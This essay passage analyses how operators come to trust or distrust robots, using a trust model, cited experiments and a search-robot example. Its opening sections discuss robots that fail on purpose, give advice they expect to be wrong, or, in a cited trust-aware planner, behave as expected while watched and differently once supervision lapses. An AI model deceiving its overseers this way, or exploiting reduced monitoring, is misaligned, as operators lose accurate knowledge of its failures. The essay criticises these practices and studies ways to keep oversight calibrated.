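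The simplest alternative to deliberate failure is to tell the person what the robot can't do. If the robot said that it usually breaks glasses and the person then took over the glass, the team would avoid the average loss of 7.8 points and the robot could move every bottle. The robot arm that Chen and colleagues used could not speak, but a screen or a printed label would do. They reply that people may ignore warnings about a machine that has long worked well, as Tesla drivers do when they take their hands off the wheel. That is a good reason to add a demonstration, but it doesn't justify hiding that the failure is deliberate. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a single early failure made people check more thoroughly for the rest of the session. Trainers could try to get the same effect with a failure they announce as an exercise, although it might be weaker.

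Probing is harder to disclose, because an operator who knows that a task is a test may hold back from intervening. The operator could instead agree beforehand that the software will sometimes choose tasks to find out when they intervene, without being told which tasks. This seems acceptable if the robot performs every task as well as it can and a failure would do little harm.

A clear limit would be to let the software choose the order of real tasks but never fake their results or give advice it expects to be wrong. This would rule out the deliberate failures and the reverse psychology. It would still have allowed the robot that broke glasses to follow its first plan and reach for the glass while people were most likely to stop it, although a warning would be safer.

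Even an honest ordering of tasks can hide a robot's weaknesses if the operator sees only the tasks it does well. *Trust-Aware Planning* by Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) describes a robot that takes the route its supervisor expects while trust is low, and a more efficient but surprising route once trust is high and the supervisor watches less. In an experiment with 79 people, this approach was more efficient overall than always taking the expected route, and people trusted the robot more than one that always took the more efficient route. But the planner saves effort because people watch less, and its model assumes that their trust grows whenever the robot reaches its goal unobserved. If the robot then began to fail in ways that were easy to miss, the result could be overtrust lock-in.

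Zahedi and colleagues accept complete trust as a goal only because they assume the robot's model of the task is correct. If the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the planner doesn't build more trust than the robot deserves.

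## Design measures that make lock-in less likely

Designers can weaken the loop between trust and mode by changing what the operator sees in each mode, or by changing modes at set times, under rules the operator knows beforehand. Neither measure needs software that estimates the operator's trust and acts on it.

### Showing what the robot would have done

The disuse trap depends on operators being unable to see how well the robot would perform while they are in manual mode, so the most direct remedy is to show them. For example, while the operator steers the maze robot, the screen could show the route the robot would have taken.

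In the illustrative trust model, such a display supplies evidence about the robot at a rate r while the operator works by hand:

dT/dt = u a (c − T) + (1 − u)[b(m − T) + r(c − T)].

As before, trust T moves toward the robot's success rate c at rate a while the robot works, and back toward the prior impression m at rate b in manual mode, and u is the share of time in autonomous mode. If a and b are equal, trust rests where

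T = c − (c − m)(1 − u) / [1 + (r/b)(1 − u)].

The display flattens the S-shaped curve on the right side of this equation. Its steepest possible slope falls from k(c − m)/4 to k(c − m)/[4(1 + r/b)], so two stable states now require

k(c − m) > 4(1 + r/b).

With the earlier numbers (c = 0.9, m = 0.3, k = 20), the left side is 12. If r equals b, the right side is 8, so two stable states remain possible for operators whose self-confidence lies between about 0.69 and 0.74. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.6 no longer has a low-trust resting state, and trust climbs to about 0.90 from any starting point. For this operator, r = 0.38b would be enough to remove the low-trust state. Once r reaches 2b, no level of self-confidence allows two stable states.

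Disuse can persist even with only one stable state. At r = 2b, an operator with a self-confidence of 0.8 settles at a trust of 0.71 and lets the robot work only 14 percent of the time. This operator needs much stronger evidence to use the robot regularly.

The evidence for this measure comes mostly from models. In Gao and Lee's simulated recovery, only operators who could see the automation while in manual mode resumed using it after the repair. Nobody has measured r for a real display, and r may be low if the display shows only plans.

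A plan is weaker evidence than an action with a visible result because a bad robot can also draw a good route. Suppose a good robot draws a sensible route 95 percent of the time, and a robot that clips doorways draws one 85 percent of the time. If the good robot completes 95 percent of its runs and the other completes 60 percent, one completed run is as much evidence that a robot is good as about four sensible routes. The operator's steering also protects the robot from its own mistakes. The software redraws the route from the new position each time the operator moves, so an early wrong turn never leads the robot into a dead end.

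The operator also has to judge the plan, and their existing distrust of the robot may bias that judgment. Predictions that the operator's own work will test are more useful. If the software marks a doorway as too narrow and the operator drives through it easily, the operator can see the mistake and the software can record it.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, studied what people learn from advice when they never see whether it was right. They repeated the Dalhousie color task with 80 people. Participants answered alone, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for half of them and fell by the same amount for the others. Trust did not change significantly in either group. But when participants disagreed with the aid, they switched to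 its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant by itself.

People were probably less sure of themselves on the trials they got wrong, and a better aid disagrees with them mostly on those trials. They could therefore make better use of the aid without noticing that it had improved. Designers who test a display should measure whether operators use the robot more, since this benefit might not show up in trust ratings. In the disuse trap, though, operators have to hand over control before the robot acts, and it is unclear whether agreeing with single recommendations would lead them to do so.

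Displays also take attention. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier work and concludes that showing people more about an automated system tends to raise both trust and workload. Too much detail can also distract them from what matters, and information they cannot interpret can reduce trust. The paper's solution is software that estimates the operator's trust and workload, then changes how much it shows. A designer who doesn't want software to steer trust could instead show the comparison after each run, when the operator has time.

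### Scheduling trials of a distrusted robot

A scheduled trial shows the operator the robot's results instead of its plans. The robot works at set times even if the operator would not choose to use it, so its use depends less on the operator's trust. It makes sense to schedule trials after a repair or a software update, when the operator's opinion of the robot is most likely to be out of date.

How often trials must happen depends on how quickly trust falls back between them. If trust drifts back as fast as it grows during use, and the other numbers stay the same, the schedule has to assign the robot about 24 percent of the working time to remove the low-trust state. If trust drifts back only a tenth as fast, about 0.3 percent is enough. The true speed of this drift is unknown, so a designer would have to start with a guess and adjust the schedule to the results.

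The trial in the earlier calculation had ten tasks and ended at the second failure. This stopping rule also limits the harm. If the designer picks tasks on which a failure adds at most five minutes of work, failures can add no more than ten minutes to the whole trial. A limit on the average loss would protect less well, since one fall down a stairwell could exceed it many times over.

Repeating the trial gives a poor robot more chances to pass by luck. A robot that succeeds on only 60 percent of tasks has about a 5 percent chance of passing one trial, but about an even chance of passing at least once in fifteen. An operator who adopts the robot at its first pass will often adopt a bad one. The operator can avoid this by judging the robot on all its results since the last repair. It also makes sense to wait longer after each failed trial before running another, unless somebody has changed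 the robot in the meantime.

Scheduled trials have a sound basis in the mathematics of exploration, but there is little direct evidence from operators that they work. They could fail if the operator stops watching, or if the safe tasks don't test what the operator doubts.

### Returning control to the operator at intervals

Overtrust lock-in calls for the opposite change. If operators have stopped noticing the robot's failures, doing the work themselves for a while may restore their attention.

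Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual control helps people notice automation failures. Over three half-hour sessions, participants used the kind of flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used in 1993, in which people had to catch engine faults that the automation missed. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many faults took it over. A control group left it automated throughout. All groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation resumed, both groups that had a manual period detected significantly more failures than before.

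*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a U.S. Navy research program, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35 percent of the failures before the manual period. Those who had a manual period caught about 62 percent afterward. Experienced pilots also benefited, although they started at a higher level. The effect faded with time, but in a further study, a second manual period half an hour after the first helped sustain it.

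An increase of this size could end overtrust lock-in. In the earlier example, the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time and the operator would succeed 90 percent of the time. If the operator notices 62 percent of the robot's failures instead of 35 percent, the robot's apparent success rate falls from 93 percent to just under 88 percent. This is below the operator's 90 percent, so the operator should take over.

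Later experiments were less encouraging. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, found no significant benefit from a return to manual control, but with 60 participants split among several groups, they could have missed a moderate effect. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave 27 of 54 students repeated five-minute periods of manual control. Those students detected more faults during these periods, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the original effect may be less dependable than it first looked.

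Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which control shifts between person and machine during the work. On average, it improved how people handled failures and critical events by about 0.3 standard deviations. This average covers many designs, so it is weak evidence about ten-minute manual periods. Johnson also found that switching in response to poor performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits, and that people may experience it as a correction. A schedule that operators know in advance avoids that impression, although it sometimes takes work away from people who are monitoring well.

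Frequent switching can have drawbacks. In preliminary results that Morrison includes, performance declined as the number of switches increased, though the decline appeared smaller when operators controlled the switches themselves. Any advantage the robot has is also lost during each manual period.

Participants in the experiment took over the engine task for ten minutes, so they practiced finding the faults they would later have to catch. A robot designer could easily lose this benefit by having the operator take the joypad, because practice at steering may not help them notice that the robot has skipped a room. The operator would do better to search a few rooms by hand after the robot has been through them.

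Manual periods might also preserve the operator's skill, but Huang and Vishnoi's model suggests that this could take a great deal of practice. With their decay setting of 2, a person who does a tenth of the tasks by hand settles at a skill of only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. To stay more skilled than an AI rated 0.5, they would have to do more than two thirds of the tasks by hand. The decay setting is illustrative, and real skills may last much longer. Johnson found only two studies that tested people's manual performance after adaptive automation, and their results were mixed.

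### Letting operators experience failures

Trainers can arrange failures so that operators learn to check more carefully while the robot works, instead of taking the work back.

The best evidence comes from the life-support simulation that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported in *Misuse of automation* in 2010 and Manzey and colleagues described again in 2012. Seeing the diagnostic aid fail once early on cut the share of people who later accepted a wrong diagnosis from about a fifth to less than a twentieth. Everyone had been warned that the aid was imperfect and told to check every diagnosis, so seeing the failure had an effect beyond that of the warning. Those who had seen it checked more thoroughly without taking significantly longer to decide.

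The drawback was that trust fell and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Reichenbach and colleagues found that a second failure reduced trust again, but by less.

Staging a failure during training to reduce overtrust could lead operators into the disuse trap. Participants in the experiment could reject a diagnosis but could not switch the aid off, so they saw the later successes that restored their trust. A robot operator might return to manual mode after the staged failure and miss those successes. Trainers should therefore continue the session for perhaps 20 more tasks before operators choose their own mode.

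Announced tests can serve the same purpose during regular work. The supervisor tells operators that some failures will be deliberate, without saying when, and points out each one soon afterward. In a search exercise, for example, the robot could be instructed to skip a room the supervisor knows is empty.

Such tests also show what share of failures the operator notices, which the operator cannot work out from the noticed failures alone. Suppose the robot does 100 ordinary tasks and the operator notices 7 failures, which suggests a success rate of 93 percent. If the operator also notices 7 of 20 planted failures, they notice about 35 percent of failures. The robot therefore failed closer to 7/0.35 = 20 times, and its success rate is closer to 80 percent.

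Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, because the same operator could easily catch 5 or 9 of them by chance. The method also assumes that planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones. If the planted ones are more obvious, the operator will seem more attentive than they are, and the robot will again look better than it is. Operators might also learn to look only for the kinds of failure that supervisors usually plant.

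### Waiting until the robot is reliable enough

If a robot is unreliable at first, its operators can come to distrust it before it improves. Delaying its release until it is more reliable gives them a better first impression, which later determines whether they are willing to try it again.

After the Dalhousie color experiments, the researchers recommended that automation be about 70 percent reliable before people start using it. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab's *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse* describes a more general pattern, in which trust keeps falling when reliability is below 70 percent and typically holds up to some degree when it is above.

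The experiments can't establish a general threshold. The improving aids started at either 50 or 70 percent, so any threshold between the two would fit the result. An aid at 50 percent was also worthless in this two-color task, but a robot that gets through half of all mazes may be very useful. When Holland and colleagues had people answer before they saw the advice, trust did not fall even among those whose aid started at 50 percent. For other systems, estimates of the level at which trust drops sharply range from 60 to 90 percent.

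In the illustrative model, the success rate needed to sustain high trust also rises with the operator's self-confidence. With a prior impression of 0.3 and k = 20, the high-trust state exists only if the robot succeeds more than about 64 percent of the time for an operator with a self-confidence of 0.5, 75 percent for one at 0.6, and 87 percent for one at 0.7. A robot that succeeds 70 percent of the time when released would keep the first operator's trust but lose that of the other two, even if their first week with it went well.

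A better threshold would be based on how well operators do the job by hand and how much worse the robot's failures are than theirs. The test has to include enough tasks, and they have to be like those in the field. A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 29 tasks in a row, so a perfect record over 29 tasks is only moderately strong evidence that a robot's success rate is above 90 percent.

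Delaying a robot's release leaves operators without help it might already give on some tasks, and a robot that learns from use may not improve in the meantime. Releasing it first for the tasks it does well reduces both problems. But a robot that is reliable at release can still become unreliable later, for example if a sensor gets dirty after a year.

### A check for a search robot

In this example, a remotely operated robot searches buildings room by room, and the operator can steer it or let it search alone. All the figures are hypothetical, but a team could collect real ones from the robot's logs, short questionnaires and a few failures introduced on purpose.

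The check begins with what the operator can see:

| Event | While the operator steers | While the robot searches alone |
|---|---|---|
| The robot chooses a route | Hidden unless the screen shows it | Visible |
| The robot hits a door frame | Does not arise | It stops, so the operator always notices |
| The robot skips a room | Does not arise | The operator notices one time in five |

In the model, k measures how sharply use depends on trust. Operators let the robot search 88 percent of the time when their trust exceeds their self-confidence by 0.1, and 12 percent when it falls short by 0.1, so k = ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1, or about 20. The robot searches 90 percent of rooms properly when its sensor is clean, but operators initially expect 30 percent. They correctly expect to search 60 percent properly themselves. Under these conditions, operators can settle in either mode if trust drifts back as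 fast as it grows during use.

Finally, lock-in depends on which failures the operator notices. With a dirty sensor, the robot searches only half the rooms properly. A quarter of its failures are collisions and three quarters are skipped rooms. The operator notices every collision but only a fifth of the skipped rooms, which is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40 percent of all failures. The robot therefore appears to succeed 80 percent of the time. In the model, that is enough to keep it in autonomous mode, although the operator would properly search ten more rooms in every hundred by hand.

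The best measure for the skipped rooms is a map that marks every room the robot has not covered. Operators abandon the robot only once its apparent success rate falls below about 75 percent, which requires them to notice more than a third of the skipped rooms. A clear map should achieve that, unless the dirty sensor also corrupts the map. Periods of manual steering would be a poor choice because steering gives no practice in spotting skipped rooms.

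Showing the robot's route is easy but probably too weak a measure against the disuse trap, because the route does not show whether the robot would hit the door frame. A better measure is to test the robot in ten rooms of a training building after each sensor cleaning. If a third failure means failing the test, a robot with a clean sensor passes 93 percent of the time and one with a dirty sensor about 5 percent.

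The trial also has to be long enough to have a lasting effect. If each room closes a tenth of the gap between the operator's trust and the robot's success rate, five rooms raise trust from 0.30 to 0.55 on average, which is still below the tipping point of 0.60, so trust would fall back. Ten rooms raise it to 0.69. A planted failure at that point could lower trust by 0.1 and send the operator back to manual mode, so the supervisor should wait until trust is close to 0.90 before testing whether the operator reads the map.
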